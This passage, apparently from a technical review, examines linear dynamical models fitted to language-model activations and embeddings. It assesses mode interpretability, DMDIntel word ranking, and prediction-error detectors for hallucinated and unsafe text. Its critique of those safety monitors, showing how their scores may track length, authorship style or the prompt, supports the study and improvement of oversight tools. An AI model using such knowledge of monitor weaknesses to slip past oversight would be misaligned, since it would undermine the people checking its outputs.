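Here $\hat A$ is the estimate, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $T$ is the number of transitions. The matrix $\Gamma$ describes how strongly the noise moves the state in each direction, and its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma)$ corresponds to the direction in which the noise moves the state least. At 95% confidence, keeping the same bound while going from 40 to 4,096 dimensions requires about 170 times as many transitions. In many cases no other method can do much better.

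The matrix $A$ is easier to estimate when disturbances decay slowly, because each one can be seen in more transitions. Older analyses suggested the opposite. If $A$ is 0.9 times a rotation, $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma)$ is 5.3, compared with 1 for a system with no memory, so the same accuracy takes about a fifth of the data. The overall strength of the noise cancels out, since stronger noise also moves the state more.

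*Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems* (Sarkar and Rakhlin, 2018) extends the analysis to systems with eigenvalues above 1. For these systems, the estimation error usually shrinks exponentially. But if several independent patterns grow at exactly the same rate, least squares can fail to converge, however strong the signal is relative to the noise. The state ends up moving along almost a single line, so we can't learn from the data how the other directions behave.

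Activations break most of the assumptions that Simchowitz and colleagues make:

| Assumption | Activations at one layer |
|---|---|
| The recorded vector is the whole state | It is a small part of the cache |
| One matrix governs every step | Statistics change with position, and the rule probably does too |
| Noise is independent from one step to the next | The unexplained part includes context that lasts for many tokens |
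| Noise is equally strong in every direction | Some directions vary far more than others |
| No eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size | Plausible, as activations don't grow exponentially along a text |

There is some evidence that the noise is Gaussian. In *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, Akrout and Wilson examined 80,000 prediction errors from extended DMD on the embeddings of language models' answers. In the three main directions, the errors closely followed a bell curve. But this doesn't show that successive errors are independent, and the data were embeddings of output text rather than activations.

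The guarantee is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate of how much data is needed. The matrix fitted to activations may still converge as data accumulate. If so, it would converge to the best one-step linear predictor for that mixture of texts, which need not match any rule the network follows.

### When several regimes are recoverable

*On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the data from a system with several regimes determine the number of regimes, their rules and the probabilities of switching, up to the order of the labels. The next state must depend only on the present state and the regime, with Gaussian noise. The regimes must have different rules, and each rule must be smooth enough to equal its own power series, as linear rules are.

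The proof treats a sequence of $T$ steps as a mixture of $K^T$ possible regime histories, each with its own probability density. Under these conditions, no density in the mixture is a weighted sum of the others, so only one mixture can produce the observed distribution. The same result holds, up to a change of coordinates and a shift, if the state is observed only through a piecewise-linear map, provided that the map is one-to-one throughout some region and only a negligible share of its outputs could come from more than one state.

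They also tested whether a practical algorithm could recover a known model. They simulated a two-dimensional state with three known regimes and passed it through a random neural network to produce up to 100 outputs. The recovered regimes matched the true ones with F1 scores of at least 0.996 out of 1. When the outputs were small synthetic videos, the score was still 0.988, but the error in the transition rules was at least ten times larger, so accurate regime labels don't guarantee accurate transition rules. They warn that the algorithms are very sensitive to their settings and often merge several regimes into one.

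These results don't cover switching that depends on the state, for example when some activations rise before a change of topic. The 2026 paper by Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues covers this case under stronger conditions. In some part of the state space, every regime must be more likely to continue than to switch. There must also be histories in which each regime fits the steps clearly better than the others do. Regimes that are more likely to continue can have more similar rules.

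Harrasse and colleagues, who fitted regimes to sentence-level activations, include an identifiability proof. They say that it describes an idealised setting and that their procedure doesn't enforce its assumptions. One mismatch is that the proof assumes the number of regimes is known, while they estimate it from the data. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the effective number of regimes, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, averaged 5.8, with a standard deviation of 1.9 across benchmarks and random seeds. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between benchmarks, but individual regimes are hard to interpret if the number in use varies this much.

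Such proofs also assume that the true system belongs to the family of models under study. Suppose the activations follow a single curved rule that multiplies small values by about 0.9 and large ones by about 0.3. A model that switches between two linear regimes depending on the state would fit this well, with one regime for small values and one for large. The fit might be stable and reproducible even though the language model contains no switch.

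### Checks that a careful study would report

At a minimum, a fitted model should be tested on how well it predicts held-out text. That text should consist of whole documents, because tokens from the same document share a topic and style, and it should include kinds of text not used in fitting.

Refitting on resampled documents shows how much the fitted model depends on which documents were sampled. Each of a few hundred repetitions draws documents at random with replacement and repeats the whole procedure, including the projection and the choice of the number of regimes. Resampling individual tokens instead would greatly understate the uncertainty. If a quantity is constant within each document, 100,000 tokens from 100 documents contain only 100 independent values of it, and the standard error of its average is about 32 times larger than it would be if the tokens were independent.

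The refits also give confidence regions for the eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues need a region in the complex plane, such as the 95% ellipses that Dawson and colleagues draw. It helps to state the region in half-lives too, because a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 can change the half-life a lot.

Resampling can't reveal a bias that every refit shares. In the measurement-noise example, the refits would cluster tightly around 0.45 even though the true value is 0.9. Detecting this bias requires a planted system, meaning artificial data with a known correct answer. For activations, one could add a weak signal with a half-life of 50 tokens to real recordings, along a chosen direction, and check whether the fit recovers that half-life. If the fitted half-life is 5 tokens, those fitted to the model's own patterns are probably too short as well.

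The opposite test is to refit the model after shuffling the vectors within each document, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did to isolate what stays constant in a text. A slow mode that still appears after shuffling probably reflects differences between documents.

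## Do the fitted modes have a meaning?

Even a mode that reappears at every refit is only a list of numbers with a decay rate. If a monitor raises an alarm because mode 7 has grown, the operator needs to know what mode 7 represents. Researchers have found directions in activations that are useful for ranking words or steering a model, but nobody seems to have shown that an individual mode, fitted across a transformer's tokens, has a meaning.

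### What would justify naming a mode?

Three conditions seem reasonable for saying that a mode has a meaning. The mode should reappear when someone refits the linear model on similar texts. It should rise and fall with a property that people can name, including on texts that weren't used to choose the name. And changing the mode should change the language model's behaviour in the way one would expect from the name.

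The condition about behaviour is needed because a direction can carry information that the network never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests for this in Llama-2-7B with pairs of prompts, such as one about someone born in the 1920s and one about someone born in the 1980s. The test replaces the first prompt's activation along a candidate direction with the second's. If the direction controls the birth year, the model's answer should move to the 1980s. According to the paper, probes fitted without regularisation tend to find directions that fail such tests.

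For a mode across tokens, an eigenvalue of 0.95 suggests that a push along the mode keeps 95% of its strength at the next token, but in a transformer such a push has no direct path to the next token's vector. An experimenter could instead add the mode's pattern at every position and check whether the output shifts as the mode's name suggests, compared with equally large pushes along random directions and the main principal component. This would test only the mode's direction. To test the eigenvalue, the experimenter could change a single word in a fixed text and check whether the resulting difference along the mode shrinks by 5% per token.

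Modes have been interpreted successfully in recurrent networks. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) studied networks that process reviews, using a linear approximation of each network's own update. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions along a line, and the state stayed where they moved it. The line was aligned with the direction used to compute the network's answer. Several architectures trained on different sentiment tasks had the same mechanism. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) added modifiers in a toy task, where "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" affected the next four. Besides the lasting mode, with an eigenvalue near 1, the network had separate, decaying modes for the two modifiers. These interpretations are credible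 because the matrix describes a real update, as in Naiman and Azencot's film-review network.

### DMDIntel

DMDIntel, the word-ranking method by Joshi and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to interpret token-axis modes in transformers. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, online posts as hateful or normal, and Reddit headlines as fake or genuine. For each text, the method then ranks the words that mattered most:

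1. Record the output of one layer's feed-forward network, not the residual stream itself, for every token.
2. Run the same instructions with no text, and subtract the resulting vector from every token's vector.
3. Fit DMD to this one text and keep the five modes with the largest amplitudes. Some variants use delay embedding, or average each amplitude over the text instead of taking its initial value.
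4. Score each token by how far the vector moved along those modes,

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{|\langle h_t - h_{t-1},\, \varphi_i\rangle|}{\|\varphi_i\|}.$$

They choose a layer in the upper half of the model, just before its vectors become much more similar to the instruction vector. Moving one layer up or down barely changes the results.

GPT-4.1 supplied the correct answers by listing up to 20 important words per text, in order. To check these rankings, two annotators ranked the words in 100 texts from each dataset. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.61 to 0.72 between the two annotators and 0.54 to 0.70 between the annotators and GPT-4.1. So GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But its lists contain the words a reader would consider important, which may not be the ones the classifier relies on.

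Recall is the share of GPT-4.1's words that appear in a method's top 20 for reviews, or top 10 for the other texts. The table shows the average recall across the three models. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the modes with the five directions in which the vectors vary most. Integrated gradients and SHAP are standard attribution methods that estimate how much each input word affects the output.

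| Text | SHAP | Integrated gradients | PCA | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Hateful posts | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fake headlines | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The abstract claims that DMDIntel "by far outperforms" all three alternatives. That is fair for SHAP, but the average lead over PCA is only 0.03. For example, on negative reviews with Llama, DMDIntel scores 0.68 and PCA 0.66. With about a thousand texts per dataset, this small lead is probably not just chance.

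Recall is also a lenient measure for short texts. In one published example, a complaint about a noisy phone, the four methods list a total of 21 different words. DMDIntel with Llama lists 19 of these, and the two it omits, "buy" and "noise", are both among GPT-4.1's ten. It therefore finds eight of the ten, while picking 19 of the 21 words at random would find about nine on average. One example is weak evidence, but Joshi and colleagues don't report a random baseline, which would show whether DMDIntel's recall is better than chance overall.

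### What happens when the top words are removed?

A masking test comes closer to measuring what the classifier uses. Joshi and colleagues blanked out each method's top-ranked words and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the method found words the classifier needed. For hateful posts, the falls were:

| Model | Integrated gradients | PCA | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|
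| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7% | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0% | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 51.2% | 44.5% |

DMDIntel comes last for Llama and Qwen. Including the reviews, PCA's words cause a larger fall than DMDIntel's in seven of the nine combinations of model and text type. The paper says that DMDIntel consistently ranks first or second, but in its table DMDIntel ranks last on accuracy in four of the nine.

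Joshi and colleagues reply that their method favours broad coverage of relevant words, while integrated gradients picks out a few explicit slurs. They add that finding a word doesn't imply that the model depends on it alone. This is a reasonable defence of DMDIntel as a way to find words that fit the label, but it weakens the claim that the modes explain the model's decision, since blanking out the words PCA picks generally does more damage.

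### What do the dynamics add?

PCA would find the same five directions if the tokens' vectors were shuffled, so its good results suggest that most of DMDIntel's performance doesn't come from the fitted dynamics. Token order still affects the PCA scores, because both methods measure the movement from one token to the next. The comparison therefore tests only the choice of directions.

Even the small advantage of the DMD directions depends on the settings. Joshi and colleagues tried four variants of DMD and reported the best one for each dataset and model. Choosing the worst variant each time would reduce the average lead over PCA from 0.03 to 0.01. On the reviews, both methods have an average recall of 0.70 when seven modes are used instead of five.

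The eigenvalues do not appear in the score. They matter only in the variants that choose modes by average amplitude, so the ranking could be good even if every predicted decay rate were wrong. One simple control would be to shuffle the vectors before fitting DMD, then score the tokens in their real order. Another would be to rank tokens by the length of $h_t - h_{t-1}$, without any modes. If the top five modes cover most of the movement, the second control could give much the same ranking.

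### Why modes resist naming

DMDIntel fits a new matrix to every text, so it has no fixed set of modes to name. When Joshi and colleagues ran the same sentences through all three models, the selected modes and their behaviour differed considerably between models, although recall stayed similar. Fitting one matrix to many texts would give each model a single set of modes, but those would still be hard to name.

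Many modes are complex-valued, which is one reason they are hard to interpret. The rotating example in the section on DMD has the mode $(1, -i)$. A mode multiplied by any non-zero number is equally valid, so $(i, 1)$, which is $i$ times the first version, describes the same mode. The real part of the first version points along the first coordinate, and the real part of the second points along the second coordinate. The data therefore determine a plane and a speed of rotation, but no particular direction in the plane. A name for such a mode would have to describe something that cycles, such as the position within a line of verse, and deception and hostility don't obviously do that.

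Complex modes also distort DMDIntel's score. Each token gets the same value from a mode as from its complex conjugate, so the top five modes may contain only three distinct patterns, and the score then counts two of them twice.

DMD separates patterns by how fast they fade, but unrelated properties can fade at the same rate. If a legal subject and a formal style both lose 2% of their strength per token, any blend of the two patterns is also a mode with eigenvalue 0.98, so the fit doesn't determine which blend is "legal". Nearly equal eigenvalues are almost as bad. If the true matrix has 0.90 and 0.91 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an error of 0.005 in each of the zeros rotates both modes by 22.5 degrees. The plane that the two modes span is much more stable. This may be why the topic fingerprints in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* are so reproducible, since they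 compare whole subspaces.

Modes need not be perpendicular, so a vector's dot product with a mode may not show how much of that mode the vector contains. For example, if the modes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, a vector equal to the second contains none of the first, but its dot product with the first is 0.8. A monitor should solve for all the amplitudes together, whereas DMDIntel scores each mode by its dot product.

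The fitted modes are also too few to represent each feature separately. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* that interpreting a language model takes thousands or even tens of thousands of features. A fit in 40 dimensions has 40 modes, so most of them must mix many features.

Song and colleagues avoid this by learning nameable features first and fitting linear relations between them. Each activation vector is a linear function of features $z_t$, which follow

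$$z_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{20} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t.$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ describe how earlier features predict later ones, and $M$ relates features at the same token. A penalty keeps most entries of these matrices near zero. Among 3,072 features from Pythia-160M, one relation links "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in court documents, and another links nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. The researchers label individual entries of $B_\tau$ and do not compute eigenvectors.

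Song and colleagues checked the method by measuring how far a known relation stands out, dividing its coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients. The score for legal text was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary regression on features from a sparse autoencoder. This gap is hard to interpret because a penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero also shrinks the standard deviation. They call the relations causal but leave interventions on them to future work. The link from "appeals" to "affirmed" might only reflect how courts write, which one could discover by counting words.

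### Editing behaviour through fitted dynamics

Aswani and Jabari used fitted linear dynamics to change what a network does. In a copy of the network, they replaced the middle layers with a Koopman autoencoder that works across layers, then edited its matrix so that images of one digit ended up among those of another. Accuracy on the chosen digit fell from 98% or 99% to zero. On their toy task, where the classes form looser clusters, it fell only to between 63% and 85%. Because they edited a copy, the experiment doesn't show that the same edit would work in the original network. It also doesn't show what any single mode means, because they rewrote the matrix as a whole.

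Nettasinghe and Joseph did test their predictions in the original network, as did Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Skifstad and colleagues average the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and benign ones, and take the difference as the concept's direction $v_k$ at layer $k$. They then push the activation $z_k$ by

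$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^{\top} z_k)\,K_k v_k,$$

where $\beta_k^*$ is the desired strength of the concept. The matrix $K_k$ comes from the layers' Jacobians and takes into account how later layers will transform the push. They report better control of toxicity, truthfulness and refusal than earlier steering methods achieve. In both studies, the meaning comes from the labelled examples that defined the direction, and the linear model only determines how to push at each layer. They show that linear dynamics can be useful for control, but neither study names a mode or works across tokens.

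The training method in *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a causal test across tokens. It fits a Koopman matrix to the last layer's vectors across each generated answer and computes the variance of the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues. During reinforcement learning, it rewards the language model for a larger variance on its better answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 49.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method, against 37.6% with a standard version of the training and 42.8% with the best alternative that had a reported average. In a separate experiment on a smaller model that also takes images as input, a stronger reward made the choice of words more random, as intended, but the strongest reward harmed performance.

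So rewarding a property of the eigenvalues changes behaviour, but it's unclear whether the eigenvalues describe something inside the model that drives exploration or mostly reflect how varied its text is. Zhang and colleagues found that directly rewarding randomness in word choice also raised the variance of the eigenvalues, which fits either explanation. The variance summarises all the modes, so it doesn't show what any one of them means.

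*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systematic study of activation time series during generation is still rare. A limited search found no experiment that changed a single token-axis mode in a transformer and checked the effect on the model's output. Harrasse and colleagues came close with their regime transplants, but they pushed activations along the step predicted by a regime's whole rule, and that step generally combines many modes.

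## Can prediction errors tell unsafe or false text from good text?

A monitor doesn't need meaningful modes if its prediction errors alone separate good text from bad. Three 2026 papers by Mohamed Akrout, Dan Wilson and a colleague develop this idea by fitting one linear model to good text and another to bad text, then checking which predicts a new text better. The method separates the classes almost perfectly on one dataset and moderately well on the others. The near-perfect result probably reflects who wrote the texts, and none of the papers tests whether token order contributes anything.

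### Two models and one score

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, try to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support. Their method starts from responses that people have already labelled:

1. Run each response through an embedding model, a separate network that turns text into vectors, and keep its final-layer vector for every token.
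2. Project these vectors onto the 500 directions in which the fitting data vary most. Call the result $y_k$ for token $k$.
3. Append products of the leading coordinates, up to fourth order, to get a longer vector $z_k$, as in extended DMD.
4. Use least squares to fit a matrix $A_c$ to the correct responses and another, $A_h$, to the hallucinated ones. Each predicts $z_{k+1}$ from $z_k$.
5. For a new response of $L$ tokens, add up each model's squared errors and compare:

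$$\Delta\mathcal{E} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\|y_{k+1}-PA_h z_k\|^2\Big)^{1/2} - \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\|y_{k+1}-PA_c z_k\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $P$ keeps only the first 500 coordinates, so errors in the appended products don't affect the score. The *differential residual score* $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ is negative when the hallucination model predicts better, and the detector flags a response whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

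The embedding model computes the vectors from the finished response, not from the activations of the language model that wrote it. The method therefore works on commercial models whose activations are private, but it can't use any information that isn't in the text.

Wilson and Akrout also modified one of the five embedding models, Llama-3, by removing the causal mask, which hides later tokens from attention. Each vector can then draw on the whole response, so $z_k$ may already contain information about token $k+1$ that helps predict the next vector. They list the smallest model, Jina-v5, as bidirectional too. Their opening illustration shows the Llama-3 score rising and falling with the truth of successive sentences in a biography. A live monitor couldn't reproduce that curve, because the vectors for an early sentence would change as later sentences arrived.

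### Results on false text

The main test uses the summarisation part of HaluEval, which has 10,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated summaries. Wilson and Akrout fitted the matrices on 2,000 entries and tested on the other 8,000:

| Embedding model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC, all lengths | AUROC, at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v5 | 0.03 | 0.877 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.927 | 0.974 |
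| F2LLM | 4.0 | 0.922 | 0.960 |
| Mistral | 7.2 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3 | 8.0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Results on the other two datasets are much weaker. FELM contains 4,427 labelled sentences on subjects such as science and mathematics, of which 785 are wrong. Wilson and Akrout fitted on 746 entries and tested on 100. Their best F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong sentences that are flagged), was 44.8, compared with 48.3 for a 2023 version of GPT-4 asked to judge the sentences. Their best balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong sentences, was 68.4%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4.

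A detector that flags every item has perfect recall, so its F1 is above zero even though it can't tell good text from bad. If a share $p$ of the items is bad, its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, or about 30% on FELM. The fitted models score clearly higher than this, but the GPT-3.5 baseline scores only 25.5%.

WikiBio consists of 238 biographies written by a language model, with a label for every sentence. Wilson and Akrout fitted on 206 biographies and tested on 32. For finding false sentences, the area under the precision-recall curve was between 82.2% and 85.3%, depending on the embedding model. Random guessing gets 73.0%, and SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree, gets 82.0%. For finding true sentences, all five versions did worse than SelfCheckGPT. These differences are hard to judge, since 32 biographies contain only about 250 sentences. Wilson and Akrout also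 don't state whether SelfCheckGPT's figures come from the same 32 biographies, which matters because the measure depends on the share of false sentences.

Some of the comparisons give the fitted models an advantage. The reported F1 and balanced accuracy use whichever threshold maximises them, apparently on the test data. The matrices are also fitted to labelled examples from the same dataset, while SelfCheckGPT and the language-model judges aren't. A classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

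### Matrices that transfer to another embedding model

Wilson and Akrout also fitted the matrices to one embedding model's vectors and tested them on another's. On HaluEval, matrices fitted to Qwen3's vectors reached a balanced accuracy of 63.0% on F2LLM's. This is surprising because even reordering the coordinates would generally ruin a fitted matrix's predictions. Wilson and Akrout suggest that different embedding models share a dynamical signature of hallucination.

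On the two smaller datasets, FELM and WikiBio, choosing the best threshold after seeing the test scores is enough to explain the transfer between embedding models. Even if the scores contained no information, the best threshold would by chance give an average balanced accuracy of about 53.6% on about 520 FELM test sentences and about 54.4% on about 250 WikiBio sentences. The reported averages over all 20 pairs of different embedding models are lower, at 52.2% for FELM and 53.9% for WikiBio.

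The HaluEval test set is far too large for the 63.0% result to be due to chance, but response length might explain it. The score is not divided by the number of tokens, so it grows with the square root of the length. If both transferred matrices predict badly but one is consistently worse, the score mostly measures length, and a threshold on it mostly separates long responses from short ones.

*Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, which Akrout and Wilson released in July 2026, offers a different explanation. They assume that one set of vectors is roughly a linear map $T$ of the other, and derive a lower bound on how much of the difference between the two matrices carries over. But the bound can't hold in general. It fails, for example, when the two matrices differ only in how they treat the first coordinate, nearly all the variation in the data is along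 that coordinate, and $T$ swaps the first two coordinates. The new vectors then barely vary along the direction where the matrices differ, so almost none of the difference carries over, although the bound implies that all of it does.

### The safety version

Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson apply the same score to unsafe text in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (August 2026). They fit a separate matrix to each of safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. To compute the score, they add the squared errors on the prompt and the response, then compare the total from the safe models with the total from the unsafe models.

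The tests used Aegis, a collection of conversations with labels for categories such as violence and self-harm, and BeaverTails, which pairs human-written prompts with responses from the language model Alpaca-7B. The table below also gives the F1 from flagging every text as unsafe. The papers don't report this F1, but it follows from the share of unsafe texts, which can be calculated from the published F1, recall and accuracy.

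| Test texts | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Fine-tuned guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, all lengths | 73.8 | about 55 | 86.8 |
| Aegis, at least 150 tokens | 77.0 | about 58 | not reported |
| BeaverTails, all lengths | 80.0 | about 71 | up to 87.3 |
| BeaverTails, at least 150 tokens | 86.7 | about 81 | not reported |
| BeaverTails, prompts only, at least 150 tokens | 83.4 | about 80 | not reported |

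On responses of all lengths, the method scores about seven points below the guard on BeaverTails and 13 below it on Aegis. Its 86.7 on BeaverTails is close to the guard's 87.3, but the 86.7 is for long responses only, while the guard was apparently tested on responses of all lengths. Fitting the matrices takes little computation but requires labelled safe and unsafe examples. This is effectively training, although Akrout and colleagues stress that their method needs no task-specific training.

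F1 also makes the long BeaverTails responses look easier to classify than they are. Flagging every response as unsafe would already score 81, and using the prompts alone scores 83.4. Accuracy is more informative here. It is about 68% when every response is flagged, 77.0% with the prompts alone, and 81.4% with prompts and responses together. The fitted matrices extract information, but much of it seems to be about what the user asked for, not how the language model answered.

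F1 on BeaverTails rises from 80.0 to 86.7 as texts get longer, and Akrout and colleagues hold that longer texts give richer dynamical signatures. But the share of unsafe texts also rises, from about 55% to 68%, which can raise F1 by itself. The share of safe texts that the method correctly passes falls from about 79% to 64%, though the choice of threshold may account for part of that fall. Some of the improvement may still be real, because Akrout and colleagues also report that the ROC curves, which don't depend on the share of unsafe texts, improve with length.

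A third dataset has 710 test samples, in which the responses contain reasoning about safety followed by a refusal. F1 was 83.7, compared with about 47 for flagging every sample. This is the widest margin of the three datasets, but refusals that follow a template probably also contain wording that is easy for a classifier to detect.

The argument for including the prompt is that some messages are unsafe only in combination. Akrout and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for the status of a parcel they can't find, and an assistant that responds by approving a $250 refund. Neither message looks dangerous alone. Their score isn't well suited to this case, because it only adds the prompt's errors to the response's. Apart from a small effect of the square roots, a given response changes the score by the same amount whatever the prompt was. The score could detect the combination only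 if the embedding model processed both messages together, and the paper doesn't say that it does.

### Same averages, different dynamics

Akrout and Wilson's theory paper gives a mathematical reason to compare predictions rather than just check where the vectors lie. It models the two kinds of text as stable linear systems with Gaussian noise, and shows that the systems can have nearly the same distribution of individual vectors (the *marginal distribution*) while moving very differently from one vector to the next.

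Suppose one system in the plane rotates its current vector by 10 degrees at each step, and another rotates its vector by 90 degrees. Both then multiply the vector by 0.9 and add independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so in both systems the long-run variance $v$ of each coordinate satisfies $v = 0.81v + 1$, which gives $v \approx 5.26$. We therefore can't tell from a single vector which system produced it.

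The predictions are another matter. The average squared distance between the two systems' predictions is

$$0.81\,(2 - 2\cos 80^\circ)\times 2 \times 5.26 \approx 14.1.$$

The noise contributes only 2 to the average squared error, so the error is 2 for the correct model and 16.1 for the wrong one. Choosing the model with the smaller error on a single step is right about 90% of the time.

Akrout and Wilson call the average squared distance between predictions the dynamical discriminability, $\delta^2$. Under their assumptions, the probability of misclassifying a response falls exponentially with its length $L$. The ratio of the average score to its random fluctuations also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$. They measured this ratio on 8,000 hallucinated HaluEval summaries with three embedding models, and it roughly followed the predicted curve.

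That agreement is weaker evidence for dynamics than it seems, because any signal that accumulates token by token grows in the same way. Suppose the two kinds of text had no dynamics, and one coordinate averaged a tenth of a standard deviation higher in false text. Guessing from one token would be wrong 48% of the time. Averaging over 400 independent tokens would reduce that to 16%, and more tokens would reduce it further. The theory's "accuracy floor" for classifiers that ignore dynamics applies only to those given a single vector. It doesn't limit a classifier that pools a whole response unless the marginal distributions are identical.

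### Do the assumptions hold?

Stability is the most plausible of the assumptions, as it was for activations. But the proof also assumes that each response has its long-run statistics from the first token. If embedding vectors behave like the activations that Lubana and colleagues studied, their statistics change with position, and this would matter most in short responses.

The theory's noise assumption conflicts with the method. If $z_k$ contains a coordinate and its square, the second entry must equal the square of the first however the text continues. The kind of Gaussian noise the theory requires would disturb the two entries separately and almost always break this relation. The bell-shaped errors that Akrout and Wilson found in three main directions therefore don't confirm the assumption for the full vector.

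Independence matters more in practice, because reading more tokens would never average away a misleading offset shared by every token in a response, such as one caused by its topic. The observed growth with $\sqrt{L}$ suggests that this isn't a severe problem on HaluEval. One could check this directly by applying the whiteness test to each model's errors on held-out responses of its own class.

The most doubtful assumption is that the models are correct. In the proof, factual text follows $A_c$ exactly, so the prediction errors of $A_c$ are pure noise. Real text follows neither matrix exactly, so the score only shows which model fits a particular text better. That could depend on whether the text is true, but also on its subject, length or writing style.

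### What the score measures

Expanding the squares shows how far the score depends on token order. For one step, the difference between the two squared errors is

$$\|y_{k+1}-PA_hz_k\|^2-\|y_{k+1}-PA_cz_k\|^2 = \underbrace{2\,y_{k+1}^{\top}P(A_c-A_h)z_k}_{\text{pairs successive tokens}} + \underbrace{\|PA_hz_k\|^2-\|PA_cz_k\|^2}_{\text{one token only}}.$$

The sum of these differences over a response always has the same sign as $\Delta\mathcal{E}$. The one-token part compares the sizes of the two predictions, and its sum would be almost the same if the vectors came in any other order.

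Even the part that pairs successive tokens depends only partly on their order. Each vector is the response's average plus a deviation from it. Reordering the tokens leaves the products of averages unchanged and can change only the products of successive deviations.

A small example shows that these order-free parts can be enough. Let the vectors have two coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and let every token be independent of the one before. The only difference between the classes is the average, which is $(1, 0)$ for correct text and $(0, 1)$ for false text. DMD then converges to

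$$A_c = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_h = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

On correct text, $A_c$ has an average squared error of 2.5 per token and $A_h$ has 3.25. After 100 tokens, the summed difference averages 75 with a standard deviation of about 21, so the classifier would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand responses. But these texts have no dynamics, and shuffling their tokens would change nothing. If the fit included an intercept, each model would predict its own class's average, and the score would measure which average the tokens are closer to.

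Good classification therefore doesn't show that true and false text follow different dynamics. Wilson and Akrout compare how true and false text are distributed along the two leading directions and find too much overlap to classify a response. This rules out only a very weak static classifier, because it uses just those two directions, while the fitted models use 500 directions and products of some of them.

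### Shuffled and static baselines

The most direct control is to shuffle the vectors within each response, refit both matrices, and test on shuffled responses. If accuracy stays the same, token order contributes nothing to the score. Shuffling only the test responses is less informative, since accuracy could fall merely because the matrices were fitted to unshuffled ones. Harrasse and colleagues used the same control on their switching model. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, a 2026 study of how meaning builds up through a sentence, retrained its classifier on shuffled sequences to test whether it relied on the path of the vectors or on something simpler, such as the word "that" appearing more often in one class.

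The shuffle should come after the embedding step, because shuffling the words would produce nonsense and the embedding model would give quite different vectors. Vectors shuffled after embedding would still hold traces of the original word order, since the embedding model processed the text in that order. But that wouldn't invalidate the test, which measures whether the fitted transitions add anything to what the individual vectors already contain.

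A static baseline should have about the same flexibility as the models it replaces. One could fit an average and a covariance to each class's vectors, using the same 500 directions and appended products, and score each token by which class it fits better. Both methods should use the same labelled texts, with thresholds chosen on separate data. Simpler baselines, such as response length or word counts, would show how much of the task can be done without an embedding model.

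Token order can help in related tasks. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares a recurrent network with a classifier that judges each token separately from the same features, and the recurrent network's AUROC was 11 points higher. Token order alone accounted for 44% of that gain, or about five points. However, the task was to label every token, and hallucinated tokens come in runs. Knowing one neighbour's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about a token's label, which gives sequence models an advantage they wouldn't have when judging a whole response. No comparable figure exists for the differential residual score.

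### Style and length in the datasets

The way *HaluEval* was built probably explains the near-perfect result on it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write plausible but false counterparts to correct texts, then choose the more convincing of two attempts. For the summaries, people wrote the correct versions, which came from the CNN/Daily Mail collection of news articles, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. A detector that recognised ChatGPT's style could therefore score perfectly without checking any facts.

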